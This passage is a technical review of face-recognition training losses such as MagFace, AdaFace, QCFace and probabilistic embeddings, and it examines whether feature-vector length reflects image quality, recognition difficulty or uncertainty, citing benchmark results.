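- The angle with the margin added, θ_y + m(a), lies between 0° and 90°.

At the upper bound the second term vanishes, so the derivative is positive. At the lower bound the first term is smaller than sK, and the condition on λ makes the second term large enough to outweigh it, so the derivative is negative. The conditions also make the loss strictly convex in a, so its derivative increases with length. The derivative therefore crosses zero exactly once, at the best length.

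Monotonicity holds because moving the face closer to its centre lowers both 1 − P and sin(θ_y + m(a)). This lowers the derivative at every length, so the derivative crosses zero at a greater length. Moving the other centres further away has the same effect because it lowers 1 − P.

With the published functions, the best length is 35 when (1 − P) sin(θ_y + m(a)) is about 0.10, as it would be for a face the network already matches to the right person with high probability. For an image the network cannot recognize, that product is close to 1 and the best length is about 11.6.

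The condition requires λ to be at least 25.8 for margins of 0.40 to 0.80, so the published value of 35 is enough. Meng and colleagues also used 35 with margins of 0.35 to 1.00 and 0.25 to 1.60, which would need about 42 and 87. The proof doesn't cover those two settings, but the networks still trained, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The 90° condition may not hold for unrecognisable faces. Meng and colleagues argue that it almost always holds for an image that the network ranks correctly among a large number of people, but they assume that the angles to different centres are spread uniformly. In 512 dimensions, nearly all random directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to any given vector. An unrecognisable face could easily be more than 67° from its centre, and adding even the smallest margin, 23°, then takes it past 90°. Beyond 90° the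 sine falls and the ordering reverses, although only slightly. When P is close to zero, the best length is 11.6 at 90° and 12.0 at 110°.

A more serious limit is that the proof assumes length can vary freely and, like the earlier derivative for cross-entropy, covers only training images. Only experiments can show whether the lengths for new photographs follow the same pattern.

### Closeness to the right person and image quality

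The proof is about angles between a feature vector and the centres of labelled people, not about blur, noise, lighting or pose. In slides for a November 2021 talk, Meng (2021) states the monotonicity result in terms of "hardness of recognition", then lists as one conclusion that magnitudes can represent quality. That conclusion needs the further premise that faces are hard to recognise mainly because the pictures are bad.

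A good photograph can have a short vector because of the person, the label or the rest of the collection. If two people in the training data look alike, each is close to the other's centre, so by the monotonicity result their photographs should have shorter vectors than equally good photographs of someone distinctive. A sharp photograph labelled with the wrong name should also have a short vector, because it is far from the centre for that name. So should a good photograph of someone at a much younger age than in their other pictures.

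The direction of the link between magnitude and quality is also a design choice. Meng and colleagues introduce the growing margin by "assuming a positive correlation between the magnitude and quality". If they had instead chosen a margin that shrinks as vectors get longer and a regulariser that penalises long vectors, a mirror image of the same proof would show that harder faces have longer vectors. The proof shows that the loss does what its designers intended, but it can't be evidence that length naturally measures quality.

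Closeness to the correct centre is a reasonable proxy for biometric utility, since a face near its own centre and far from the others should be easy to match. Closeness is much less closely related to perceptual quality.

### What MagFace's lengths track in practice

Meng and colleagues plotted feature length against difficulty for 512 training images. With ordinary softmax, length was almost unrelated to the loss. With ArcFace, faces close to their class centres had widely varying lengths, and the shortest vectors among hard faces were longer than the shortest among easy ones. With MagFace, length rose clearly with closeness to the centre, as its loss is designed to ensure.

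ArcFace probably gives hard faces long vectors because each training step with a cosine loss tends to lengthen a vector more when it is at a large angle from its target. The suggestion that a hard face needs a long vector to satisfy the fixed margin can't be right, because ArcFace's margin depends only on angles.

Photographs from outside the training data are a stronger test. Meng and colleagues sorted 100,000 images from IJB-C, the successor to the IJB-A benchmark, into eight bands by feature length, from below 24 to 36 and above, and averaged the pixels in each band. The average face showed more detail in each longer band. This suggests that the pictures were better, but the difference could also come from pose. Averaging blurs even sharp faces if they are turned in different directions, and Meng and colleagues say that the faces in the longer bands tend to be more frontal.

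On CFP-FP, a benchmark that mixes frontal and profile photographs, feature lengths peaked near 28 for profiles and near 34 for frontal faces. Images with lengths around 15 showed no face or a very noisy one. As length increased from 20 to 40, the faces changed from profile, blurred or hidden to frontal and distinctive. A sharp profile and a blurred frontal face can therefore have similar lengths, which suggests that length reflects recognition difficulty more than perceptual quality.

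The lengths also remained partly related to angle without labels. For 500 images from IJB-B, an earlier and smaller version of IJB-C, Meng and colleagues estimated how central each image was among its neighbours in the feature space. An image scored highly if its neighbours were close and belonged to the same person. Images with longer vectors tended to score higher.

The MagFace paper tests how useful the score is for recognition with error-versus-discard curves, which show the errors that remain as a system removes the images with the lowest quality scores. It plots the false non-match rate, with the threshold set to accept one impostor pair in 1,000. On three benchmarks, discarding by MagFace length gave the lowest curves overall, whether the features used for matching came from MagFace or from ArcFace. The ArcFace result shows that the score also works for a network trained with a different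 loss.

Three formulas for perceptual quality mostly did worse than MagFace, as one would expect if turned heads and covered faces cause many of the errors. The closest competitor was usually SER-FIQ, which scores how stable an image's feature vector is when different network units are switched off at random. It passes each image through the network 100 times, whereas MagFace needs only one pass. MagFace's developers ran these tests, and independent benchmarks have since compared it with newer methods.

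### Recognition accuracy and weighted averaging

MagFace was also meant to improve recognition, by keeping easy faces close to their centres and letting hard ones stay further away. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-C at three thresholds, with a 100-layer network.

| Method | One impostor accepted in 1,000,000 | One in 100,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.65 | 92.69 | 95.74 |
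| MagFace | 89.26 | 93.67 | 95.81 |
| MagFace, weighted by length | 90.24 | 94.08 | 95.97 |

The gain over ArcFace is 3.61 points at the strictest threshold but 0.07 points at the loosest. IJB-C has about 15 million impostor pairs, so roughly 15 pairs determine the strictest threshold, and small changes in the network could move that threshold considerably. CosFace, a loss that subtracts a constant from the cosine instead of adding one to the angle, scored 87.96% at the strictest threshold without using feature magnitude.

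The choice of margin matters too. In tuning tests with a 50-layer network, ArcFace accepted 83.88% of genuine pairs at the strictest threshold, while four versions of MagFace accepted 81.12%, 85.82%, 84.35% and 81.64%. Two of the four did better than ArcFace and two did worse, although all had the same average margin. Doan-Ngo, Diep and colleagues (2025), in *QCFace*, later retrained both methods and found ArcFace slightly ahead, at 82.85% against 81.64%. They were testing a competing loss, and they trained on images flipped upside down and rotated by large angles, which may not have suited either method. Still, MagFace's improvement over ArcFace looks fragile.

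The last row of the table is better evidence about length itself. IJB-C often has several images of one person. The usual procedure divides each feature vector by its length before averaging, so every image counts equally. Meng and colleagues instead averaged the vectors at their original lengths, which gives a vector of length 40 twice the influence of one of length 20. In both cases they rescaled the average to length 1 before comparing it.

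Suppose a clear picture gives the feature vector (24, 32), which has length 40, and a poor one gives (20, 0), which has length 20. If the clear picture's vector points in the right direction, scaling both vectors to the same length and then averaging them gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 to that direction. Averaging them at their original lengths gives 0.96.

On IJB-C, this change added 0.98 points at the strictest threshold and 0.16 at the loosest. The network and the images were the same, so the improvement came from the weighting, and longer vectors must have had more reliable directions on average. A measure of certainty should have this property, and some probabilistic models of embeddings lead to a similar weighting. But a score for difficulty, pose or signal strength could also give useful weights if it correlates with reliability.

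### How AdaFace uses length

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) is designed to emphasise hard training images when their quality is high and play them down when it is low. Some images are so degraded that nobody could identify the person, and a network trained to fit them may rely on clues such as clothing colour or image resolution. A sharp photograph in an unusual pose is also hard, but the network can still learn a lot from it.

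They use feature length to tell these cases apart. Since typical lengths vary between networks, they first convert each length to

ẑ = (‖z‖ − μ)/(σ/h), limited to the range −1 to 1,

where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of length during training, and h is 0.33. A vector of average length gets 0, and one about three standard deviations longer gets 1. The logit of the correct person is then

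s [cos(θ_y − mẑ) − m(1 + ẑ)],

with m set to 0.4. The formula has an angular margin of −mẑ and an additive margin of m(1 + ẑ). For a very short vector, with ẑ = −1, the additive margin disappears and the logit is the same as ArcFace's. For a vector of average length, the angular margin disappears and the logit is the same as CosFace's. For a very long vector, with ẑ = 1, the angular margin is negative and the additive margin is 2m.

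These changes matter because an angular margin affects how strongly each image influences training. The margin multiplies part of the gradient by sin(θ_y − mẑ)/sin θ_y, compared with a loss without the margin. The table gives this factor for two faces, both far enough from their centres for the network to misclassify them.

| Angle from the correct centre | Very short vector | Average vector | Very long vector |
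|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 80° | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The harder face has a factor about 14% lower than the easier one among short vectors, but about 22% higher among long vectors. ArcFace uses the short-vector pattern for every image, so it always gives less weight to the hardest faces, whether they are unrecognisable or just unusual.

### Length and perceptual quality in AdaFace

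AdaFace relies on feature length as a measure of image quality, which Kim and colleagues define by visible properties such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise. To test this measure, they compared feature length with BRISQUE scores for 1,534 training images. BRISQUE estimates perceptual quality from a single image, without a clean original for comparison. Higher scores mean worse quality, so they used 1 minus the score, which had a correlation of 0.5235 with feature length by the end of training.

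A linear relationship of that strength accounts for about 27% of the variation in length. Some of the relationship probably comes from artificial damage, because the training software randomly cropped images, changed their colours, or shrank and enlarged them to blur them. In a similar sample that Kim and colleagues sorted by length, about 62% of the 600 images with the shortest vectors had at least one of these alterations, compared with 38.5% of the rest. The correlation might be weaker among unaltered photographs.

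Even so, the result has an advantage over MagFace's plots, because Kim and colleagues found a similar correlation in a network trained with ArcFace, whose loss doesn't reward one. The correlation therefore seems to be a by-product of training with cosine losses. It doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues' finding that ArcFace lengths varied widely among easy faces, because they compared length with closeness to the right person, while Kim and colleagues compared it with a formula for visible quality.

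Kim and colleagues also compared training images whose feature vectors were at similar angles from their centres but had different lengths. Among the hard images in their examples, those with short vectors were mostly unrecognisable, while those with long vectors were recognisable. If this pattern holds generally, a vector's length contains information about the image that its angle doesn't.

A test of other quality measures makes the case for feature length less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a small network on a sixth of the training data, replacing feature length in the margin with either the BRISQUE score or the probability assigned to the correct person. They measured the average identification rate on surveillance videos.

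| Quality measure in the margin | Average on surveillance videos (%) |
|---|---|
| Feature length | 35.40 |
| Probability of the correct person | 35.17 |
| 1 minus BRISQUE | 34.55 |
| None (CurricularFace, an earlier loss) | 32.92 |

Feature length performed best, but most of the improvement over CurricularFace remained with either substitute, so the adaptive margin seems to matter more than the measure that controls it. BRISQUE was also at a disadvantage because the researchers calculated its scores before randomly altering the images.

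On the full training set, AdaFace accepted 96.89% of genuine IJB-C pairs at a false-accept rate of one in 10,000, compared with 96.03% for ArcFace and 95.97% for MagFace with weighted averaging. On TinyFace, a collection of low-resolution faces, it ranked the right person first 68.21% of the time, compared with 63.68% for CurricularFace. When trained on WebFace4M, another large training set, AdaFace scored 72.02% on TinyFace, less than a point above ArcFace's 71.11%, so better training data can apparently provide some of the same benefit as the loss.

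### Where MagFace and AdaFace disagree

MagFace and AdaFace both call feature length a sign of image quality, but they define quality differently. In MagFace, Meng and colleagues use it to mean how easily the system recognises the face. In AdaFace, Kim and colleagues consider that closer to difficulty, which they want to keep separate from quality. A sharp photo of a face in profile might therefore count as low quality in MagFace but as high quality and difficult in AdaFace.

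In MagFace, the gradient passes through the vector's length, so training can reduce the loss on a hard face by shortening its vector, which shrinks its margin. AdaFace blocks this gradient by treating ẑ as a constant, which Kim and colleagues did to keep training from shortening vectors just to get an easier margin. As a result, AdaFace has no term that makes length follow quality, and relies on the correlation between the two that cosine training happens to produce.

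MagFace and AdaFace differ most in how they treat hard images with long vectors. MagFace gives these images an even larger positive angular margin, which plays down the hardest ones, while AdaFace gives them a negative angular margin, which emphasises them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is a drawback when a sharp photograph is labelled with the wrong name. Such an image is hard and may have a long vector, so AdaFace can give the wrong label extra weight in training. MagFace should instead shorten the image's vector and reduce its margin.

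### What newer losses keep

Losses from 2025 and 2026 still use length, but their designers increasingly doubt that it is enough alone. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (Belabbaci, Wani and Terhörst, 2026) describes DQM-Face, the closest of these losses to MagFace. It keeps MagFace's regulariser, the bounds of 10 and 110, and the weight of 35. The margin ranges from 0.35 to 0.80 radians and depends on the average of two scores. One is the length, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The other comes from a small added network that takes the feature vector and is meant to estimate how useful its features are for identifying the person. DQM-Face also has a second margin that pushes faces away from the wrong centres.

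Belabbaci and colleagues argue that blur, occlusion and lighting can lengthen a feature vector and so make a poor image seem high-quality. Their evidence is a set of heat maps in which a version of their method that used only vector length sometimes responded to the background or the edge of the face. The heat maps don't show that the vectors got longer, and Yu and Wei found that motion blur shortened the vectors in the face network they tested.

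The second score helped only slightly. When one in 100,000 impostor pairs was accepted on IJB-C, the version with length alone accepted 94.45% of genuine pairs, and the version with equal weights accepted 94.78%. Giving the second score a weight of 0.3 lowered the figure to 94.34%, while 0.4 raised it to 94.83%. This uneven pattern suggests that some of these differences are noise.

The published loss has no term that favours a high value of the added score, and a higher score makes the margin larger. If gradients pass through the score, training pushes it down for every image, most strongly for difficult ones. The score may then reflect difficulty for much the same reason that feature length does in MagFace.

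*FunFace* keeps AdaFace's two margins and normalised length, but also uses a ratio that compares a face's closeness to the correct class centre with its closeness to the nearest wrong one.

QCFace makes a larger change. Doan-Ngo and colleagues object that in MagFace the angle affects the gradient for length and the length affects the gradient for the angle, so an unstable value of one can disturb the other. They also object that AdaFace leaves length without any target. Their loss goes back to ArcFace's constant margin and trains length with a separate term,

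k p (1/a + a/100²) + (1 − p)(1/a + a/1²),

apart from an offset that doesn't affect training. Here p is the network's probability for the correct person, which the calculation treats as a constant. The first part is lowest at length 100 and the second at length 1, so p decides where between them the best length falls. In the supplement, Doan-Ngo and colleagues choose k so that the best length at p = 0.5 is halfway between the bounds, which makes k about 3,400. The best length is then about 19 when p is 0.1, 50.5 when p is 0.5, and 87 when p is 0.9.

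In QCFace, a feature vector's length explicitly encodes how confidently the network identifies a training image. Length is only partly separated from direction, because that confidence, p, depends on the angles, and length still affects how fast a vector turns during training.

In the QCFace paper's own comparison, QCFace accepted 88.85% of genuine IJB-C pairs at a threshold that let through one impostor pair in a million, six points more than ArcFace. On IJB-B at the same rate, it accepted 34.42%, compared with 36.71% for ArcFace. A small network also needed ordinary ArcFace training first, because p means little before the network can recognise anyone. Without it, accuracy on LFW, an easy benchmark, fell from 99.1% to 81.6%.

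Doan-Ngo and colleagues report that QCFace gives short vectors to both mislabelled and unrecognisable photographs. They see this as useful for cleaning up datasets, but also as a limitation, because vector length doesn't separate the two kinds of image. This confirms the earlier point about MagFace's proof that when training ties length to the correct label, a short vector can result from a wrong label rather than poor image quality.

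Dilaver and Riggan (2026), in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*, remove length from the margin. They found that the vectors of low-quality images all have similar lengths, so length helps little in ranking images within a surveillance collection. Their margin instead depends on a "local probability", a softmax over the correct person's centre and the wrong centres nearest to the face.

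On 1,000 training images, this probability had a correlation of about 0.5 with SER-FIQ scores, while length had a correlation of only 0.10. Kim and colleagues' figure of 0.52 was the correlation between length and visible quality, as estimated by BRISQUE. Length may therefore follow how a picture looks more closely than how stable its features are, though the two studies also used different networks and images.

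Unlike length, local probability can be computed only for people in the training data, because it requires the correct person's centre. For new photographs, Dilaver and Riggan use a separate image-quality model to decide how strongly to apply the part of their network that they adapted to poor images.

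## Probabilistic face embeddings and explicit uncertainty

MagFace and AdaFace estimate quality from the length of the vector that the network uses for matching. A network can also estimate that vector's uncertainty with a separate output. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (Shi and Jain, 2019) does this by representing each face as a probability distribution over feature vectors instead of a single vector.

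### Why degraded faces of different people match

Shi and Jain took one good photograph of each person in LFW, degraded it step by step with blur, occlusion or random noise, and compared feature vectors from a 64-layer network by cosine similarity. With more damage, the similarity between a photograph and its degraded copy fell to about 0, while the similarity between degraded photographs of different people rose towards 1. A system using these scores would reject the right person and accept the wrong one, both with scores that look decisive.

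*Probabilistic Face Embeddings* describes a "feature ambiguity dilemma", in which the network must give every picture a vector and gives badly degraded faces similar vectors, whoever they show. Cosine similarity can't reveal the problem, because two copies of the same picture always have a similarity of 1, even if the picture contains no face.

### A Gaussian for each face

Shi and Jain represent each face image as a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a separate variance σ² for each of 512 dimensions. The mean is the feature vector from an ordinary trained network, rescaled to length 1. They leave that network unchanged and add a small two-layer network, which predicts the variance from the features that the original network uses to compute its vector. Because the mean has the same magnitude for every image, the quality signal is the variance.

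A distribution with one variance per dimension can represent low uncertainty about some features and high uncertainty about others, which a single length can't do. Shi and Jain trained a decoder to turn feature vectors back into faces, then used it to reconstruct faces from vectors sampled from the distributions. For a low-quality photograph, the reconstructed faces all kept the thick eyebrows visible in the picture, but their eye shapes differed. For a picture that the face detector had selected by mistake, the reconstructions varied widely.

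### The mutual likelihood score

To compare two faces, Shi and Jain ask how likely it is that both distributions produced the same feature vector. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with a mean equal to the difference of the means and a variance equal to the sum of the variances. The mutual likelihood score is the logarithm of that distribution's density at zero, added up over all D dimensions:

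s = −½ Σ_l [ (μ_i,l − μ_j,l)² / (σ²_i,l + σ²_j,l) + ln(σ²_i,l + σ²_j,l) ] − (D/2) ln 2π.

Here i and j are the two pictures, and l indexes the dimensions. The fraction is a squared distance that counts for less in uncertain dimensions. The logarithm penalizes uncertainty even if the two means are identical. The last term is the same for every pair. If all the variances were equal, the score would rank pairs by the distance between their means, which for vectors of length 1 gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. *Fast and Reliable Probabilistic Face Embeddings in the Wild* (2021) notes that research on word embeddings already used this formula under the name "expected likelihood kernel".

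As a one-dimensional example, suppose a sharp face has a variance of 0.01 and a blurred face has a variance of 0.25.

| Difference between the means | Two sharp faces | One sharp, one blurred | Two blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | −0.25 | −0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | −5.21 | −0.73 | −0.82 |

Two sharp faces 0.1 apart score 0.79, while a sharp and a blurred face the same distance apart score −0.26 because the penalty for uncertainty is larger. At a distance of 0.5, the order reverses. The sharp pair scores −5.21, which is strong evidence that the faces show different people, while the sharp and blurred pair scores −0.73, since blur could account for the gap. The two pairs score equally at a distance of about 0.24.

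The last column shows how the score addresses the dilemma. Two blurred faces with identical means score −0.57, well below two sharp faces that differ slightly. When Shi and Jain repeated their degradation experiment with this score, the scores for degraded pictures of different people still rose, but levelled off below those of most genuine pairs.

### What the variance learns

Shi and Jain train the added network to maximise the average score over pairs of photographs of the same person. If the embeddings of two such photographs differ by d in one dimension and their variances sum to v, the loss depends on d²/v + ln v, which is lowest when v = d². The network therefore learns to predict how much the embeddings of photographs like these usually differ when they show the same person. The variance covers differences from any cause, so a sharp photograph of a face in profile can also have a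 large variance.

The loss uses only pairs of photographs of the same person. Two badly blurred photographs in a pair may also have vectors close together because of the dilemma, and such a pair pushes the predicted variance down. The method therefore depends on training pairs that combine a poor photograph with a better one.

### Combining several pictures

If a system has several pictures of one person, it can multiply their distributions. When the errors in the pictures are independent, the result in each dimension is a Gaussian with

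1/σ̂² = Σ_i 1/σ_i² and μ̂ = σ̂² Σ_i μ_i/σ_i².

Each picture's weight is the inverse of its variance. Suppose a sharp picture gives a mean of 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and a blurred one gives a mean of 0.2 with a variance of 0.25. Their weights are 100 and 4, so the combined mean is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average. The combined variance is 1/104, or about 0.0096. It would be the same if both pictures had given the same mean, because it depends only on the two variances.

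Neighbouring video frames repeat the same errors, so adding up their certainties (1/σ²) would make the result look far too certain. Shi and Jain therefore use the smallest variance in each dimension as the combined variance. If each image has the same variance in every dimension, the combined mean is a quality-weighted average. MagFace's averaging by length is the special case in which length is proportional to 1/σ².

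On IJB-C, Shi and Jain first tested weighted fusion with cosine similarity for matching, then fusion with the mutual likelihood score. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted.

| Method | One impostor accepted in 100,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 70.10 | 85.37 | 96.91 |
| Weighted fusion | 83.14 | 92.38 | 97.36 |
| Weighted fusion and the new score | 89.64 | 93.25 | 97.17 |

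The mean vectors came from the same network in all three rows, so the variance produced the gains. The gains are large only at strict thresholds, where a few confident false matches between poor pictures can determine the result. A surveillance benchmark showed a similar pattern. When the system compared video with a single still photograph of each person, it ranked the right person first 50.16% of the time with the full method and 50.00% without it. But when it also had to reject strangers, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the full method raised correct identifications from 7.22% to 31.88%, because the variance made scores from different searches much easier to judge against one threshold.

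### Learning the mean and variance together

Shi and Jain keep the mean fixed, so learning the uncertainty can't improve the features. In *Data Uncertainty Learning in Face Recognition*, Chang, Lan and colleagues (2020) train the mean and variance together in two ways.

The first is a classifier that adds random noise to the mean for each training image, s = μ + εσ, where ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and classifies s instead of μ. Noise makes classification harder, so the classification loss alone would push σ towards zero. Chang and colleagues add a second term that penalises the distance between the predicted distribution and a standard Gaussian, which pushes σ back up. A large σ then adds least to the loss on images that the network would struggle to classify anyway.

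The weight of the second term, λ, strongly affects both the predicted spread and accuracy on IJB-C. The ordinary network accepted 75.3% of genuine pairs on that benchmark at a threshold that accepted one impostor pair in 100,000.

| λ | Average predicted spread | Genuine pairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 64.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 88.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.8 |

Training on the same images with λ set to 0.01 and 0.1 gave similar accuracy, but the average σ differed by more than half. The size of σ therefore depends partly on λ and can't be a direct estimate of how far the vectors scatter. Ranking images by σ may still be useful.

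The second method starts from a trained network and uses its weight vector for each person, w, as the target for the mean, μ. In each dimension the loss is (w − μ)²/2σ² + ½ ln σ², which for a given μ is lowest when the variance, σ², equals the squared error. An image far from its person's centre gets a large variance, which reduces its influence on the mean. As with MagFace, a wrong label would have the same effect as a poor-quality image.

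Chang and colleagues use cosine similarity for matching and average the vectors in each template equally. This discards the variance after training, so any improvement must come from better mean vectors. With a small network, the classifier accepted 88.25% of genuine pairs at the threshold above, compared with 86.24% for their own version of Shi and Jain's method. With a larger network, the classifier accepted 88.18%, less than Shi and Jain's method (89.77%) and the regression version (90.23%) but more than the ordinary network (83.06%).

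In a test more directly about image quality, they blurred 40% of the training images. The ordinary network's rate fell from 75.3% to 39.7%, but the classifier's fell only from 88.3% to 84.2%. The classifier made relatively fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on training images with low or medium variance, and more on those with high variance. It seems to have stopped fitting the worst images, which may explain why its rate fell less.

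Chang and colleagues also object that the mutual likelihood score is slow. They report 88 seconds for 6,000 comparisons, against less than one second for cosine similarity. Shi and Jain report 15 nanoseconds per comparison, against 4 for cosine similarity. The two papers' times for the mutual likelihood score differ by a factor of about a million, which must come mostly from the software rather than the formula.

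### A distribution on the sphere

Face networks trained with ArcFace or CosFace compare directions, so their vectors effectively lie on a sphere. In *Spherical Confidence Learning for Face Recognition*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that a Gaussian with independent dimensions doesn't fit vectors on a sphere. The squares of a unit vector's entries must add up to 1, so the entries can't vary independently.

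They use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the part of a round Gaussian on a sphere. Its density at a unit vector z is

p(z) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·z),

where μ is the mean direction, κ is the concentration parameter, d is the number of dimensions and C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and as κ grows the distribution narrows towards μ.

A small separate network predicts κ, while μ stays fixed at the direction given by the original face network. The magnitude of the feature vector again plays no part. For a training face at angle θ from its person's centre, the loss is −κ cos θ − ln C_d(κ), apart from a constant. High confidence (a large κ) lowers the first term for faces close to the centre but raises the second for all faces. The loss is lowest when the average cosine between μ and a direction drawn from the distribution equals cos θ.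 In 512 dimensions, the best κ is therefore about 107 for a cosine of 0.2, 341 for 0.5 and 1,136 for 0.8.

Like feature length in MagFace, κ therefore rises with closeness to the labelled person. Li and colleagues illustrate this with their training data, in which pictures of the *Breaking Bad* character Walter White are mislabelled as Hank Schrader. The network learned to give mislabelled pictures low confidence.

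They first tried training κ with Shi and Jain's score, but the loss became numerically undefined. The table compares their method with the Gaussian version of Shi and Jain's by the percentage of genuine IJB-C pairs each accepts when set to accept one impostor pair in 100,000. Each figure is an average over six training runs.

| Original network | Original | Shi and Jain's method | Spherical confidence |
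|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, 34 layers | 88.72 | 89.13 | 90.82 |
| CosFace, 100 layers | 93.86 | 94.09 | 94.78 |
| ArcFace, 34 layers | 88.95 | 89.19 | 90.75 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 93.15 | 92.95 | 94.04 |

Spherical confidence improved the result by about two points with the smaller networks and one with the larger ones. Shi and Jain's method changed it by less than half a point in each case, although it had added almost 20 points in their own test and nearly 7 in Chang and colleagues' test with a larger network. The three studies used different networks and training data, but the most likely reason for the smaller gains is that better original networks leave fewer errors for a variance to correct.

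### When length can be the concentration

Apart from its normalizing constant C_d(κ), the von Mises–Fisher density depends on μ and κ only through the product κμ, a vector with direction μ and length κ. A feature vector f can therefore represent a distribution with mean direction f/‖f‖ and concentration ‖f‖, without a separate output for κ.

Combining pictures then becomes simple. Multiplying two densities gives

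exp(f₁·z) exp(f₂·z) = exp((f₁ + f₂)·z),

so the combined distribution belongs to the vector f₁ + f₂. MagFace's averaging of vectors at their original lengths gives the same direction. If two pictures both have the vector (6, 8), the sum has length 20, twice the concentration of either. If their vectors are (6, 8) and (8, −6), which are at right angles, the sum is (14, 2) and the concentration is only 14.1. Vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Disagreement between pictures therefore reduces certainty, which it doesn't do in the Gaussian formula. Repeated video frames are still a problem, since ten copies of one picture would make the vector ten times as long.

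All this is valid only if a vector's length accurately predicts the spread of directions. If each person's ideal direction is the one a perfect picture would give, then among pictures whose vectors have length 40, the ideal directions should scatter around the observed ones as a distribution with κ = 40 predicts. Among pictures with length 20, they should scatter more widely, to the degree that κ = 20 predicts.

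The algebra of Gaussians suggests when feature length could indicate certainty. *Bayesian Metric Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Image Retrieval* (2023) explains that a Gaussian with a mean of length 1 and the same variance σ² in every direction becomes a von Mises–Fisher distribution with concentration κ = 1/σ² when restricted to the unit sphere. Repeating the calculation for a mean of length m gives κ = m/σ², so length is proportional to concentration if σ² is the same for every picture. Dimming a picture breaks this condition in a network without biases, because any noise already in the picture shrinks along with the signal and the spread of directions stays the same.

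Raw lengths can also be on the wrong scale to serve as concentrations. MagFace's vectors for new faces are mostly between 20 and 40 long. In 512 dimensions, a concentration of 30 gives an average cosine of about 0.06 with the mean direction, while the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. With directions that uncertain, a network could hardly recognise anyone. Multiplying all lengths by a constant could correct the scale. Weighted averages don't need this correction because they depend only on the ratios between lengths.

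### Training length as a concentration

In Scott and colleagues' classifier, which uses vector length as the concentration, the class weights are distributions too. In high dimensions, short vectors give such flat distributions that the network received almost no gradient and failed to train. The researchers therefore initialized the class weights at lengths that give an average cosine of 0.4 (a length of about 244 in 512 dimensions) and multiplied the feature vectors by a fixed factor.

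Training an embedding's length to act as concentration didn't reliably make it a better predictor of errors. The table shows the AUROC for using length to separate right from wrong answers, both with the loss that trains length this way and with fixed-scale softmax.

| Loss | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-scale softmax | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| von Mises–Fisher | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

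The new loss did better on digits and simple pictures of clothing, but worse on both sets of photographs. Scott and colleagues suggest that vector length carries a signal even under fixed-scale softmax because training pulls an ambiguous picture towards several labels, and these pulls cancel, leaving its vector near the origin. Cosine updates don't shorten a vector directly, but pulls that cancel would lengthen it less than pulls that agree.

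*A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to image retrieval. Training compares each image with a proxy, a learned vector that represents a class. The length of the image's embedding sets the concentration of its distribution. Each proxy's distribution has a separate concentration for every dimension, so it can represent, for example, a bird species that varies a lot in colour but little in beak shape. The loss compares the two distributions using the expected likelihood kernel, estimated from five random samples.

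The method raised the share of searches whose first result was correct from 63.2% to 64.8% for birds, from 78.8% to 82.1% for cars and from 76.2% to 76.6% for retail products. Embedding length contributed only a small part of the gain. In a separate comparison, more flexible proxies added 2.1 percentage points for birds and 1.7 for cars, and using the lengths of the image embeddings added another 0.6 and 0.3. All the searches used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so length mattered only during training, where longer vectors have more influence on the loss.

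Kirchhof and colleagues show the training pictures of cars with the shortest and longest vectors as evidence that length reflects uncertainty. Many of the pictures with short vectors were cropped so that part of the car was missing, or contained several distracting objects. Those with long vectors had good lighting and camera angles that made the cars easy to identify. The contrast also appeared within single classes, so distinctive car designs can't fully explain it. But sorting pictures by vector length can't establish that the spread of directions has the right size.

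### Tests of the predicted spread

In *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, Kirchhof (2024) recalls a visitor to a conference poster asking how anyone knew the learned variances were correct. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) answer this question with a proof and an experiment in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*.

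The proof assumes that each image is generated from a hidden direction on a sphere, with some information lost, and that the directions that could have produced the image follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The MCInfoNCE loss is computed on directions sampled from the predicted distributions, and it is lower when samples from matching images are closer together than samples from other images. If there are unlimited comparison images and the hidden directions are spread evenly over the sphere, the network that minimises this loss recovers the correct concentration for every image, and the correct mean directions up to a rotation of the whole sphere.

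Simulations in ten dimensions with known concentrations tested this. When the true concentrations lay between 16 and 32, the predicted ones had a rank correlation of 0.82 with them and a typical error of about 6. Between 64 and 128, the correlation fell to 0.64, so the network still ranked inputs roughly by certainty, but the typical error rose to 125, mostly because the predictions were far too high. A separate network predicted the concentration, so the simulations tested the loss and not vector length.

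A second experiment did use length as κ, with CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-18. The true concentrations were unknown, so the experiment compared length with how much of each picture remained after random cropping and with how much people disagreed about its class. The table includes two other losses for probabilistic embeddings. Higher correlations are better in every column.

| Loss | True concentration, simulated data | Crop size | Human disagreement |
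|---|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

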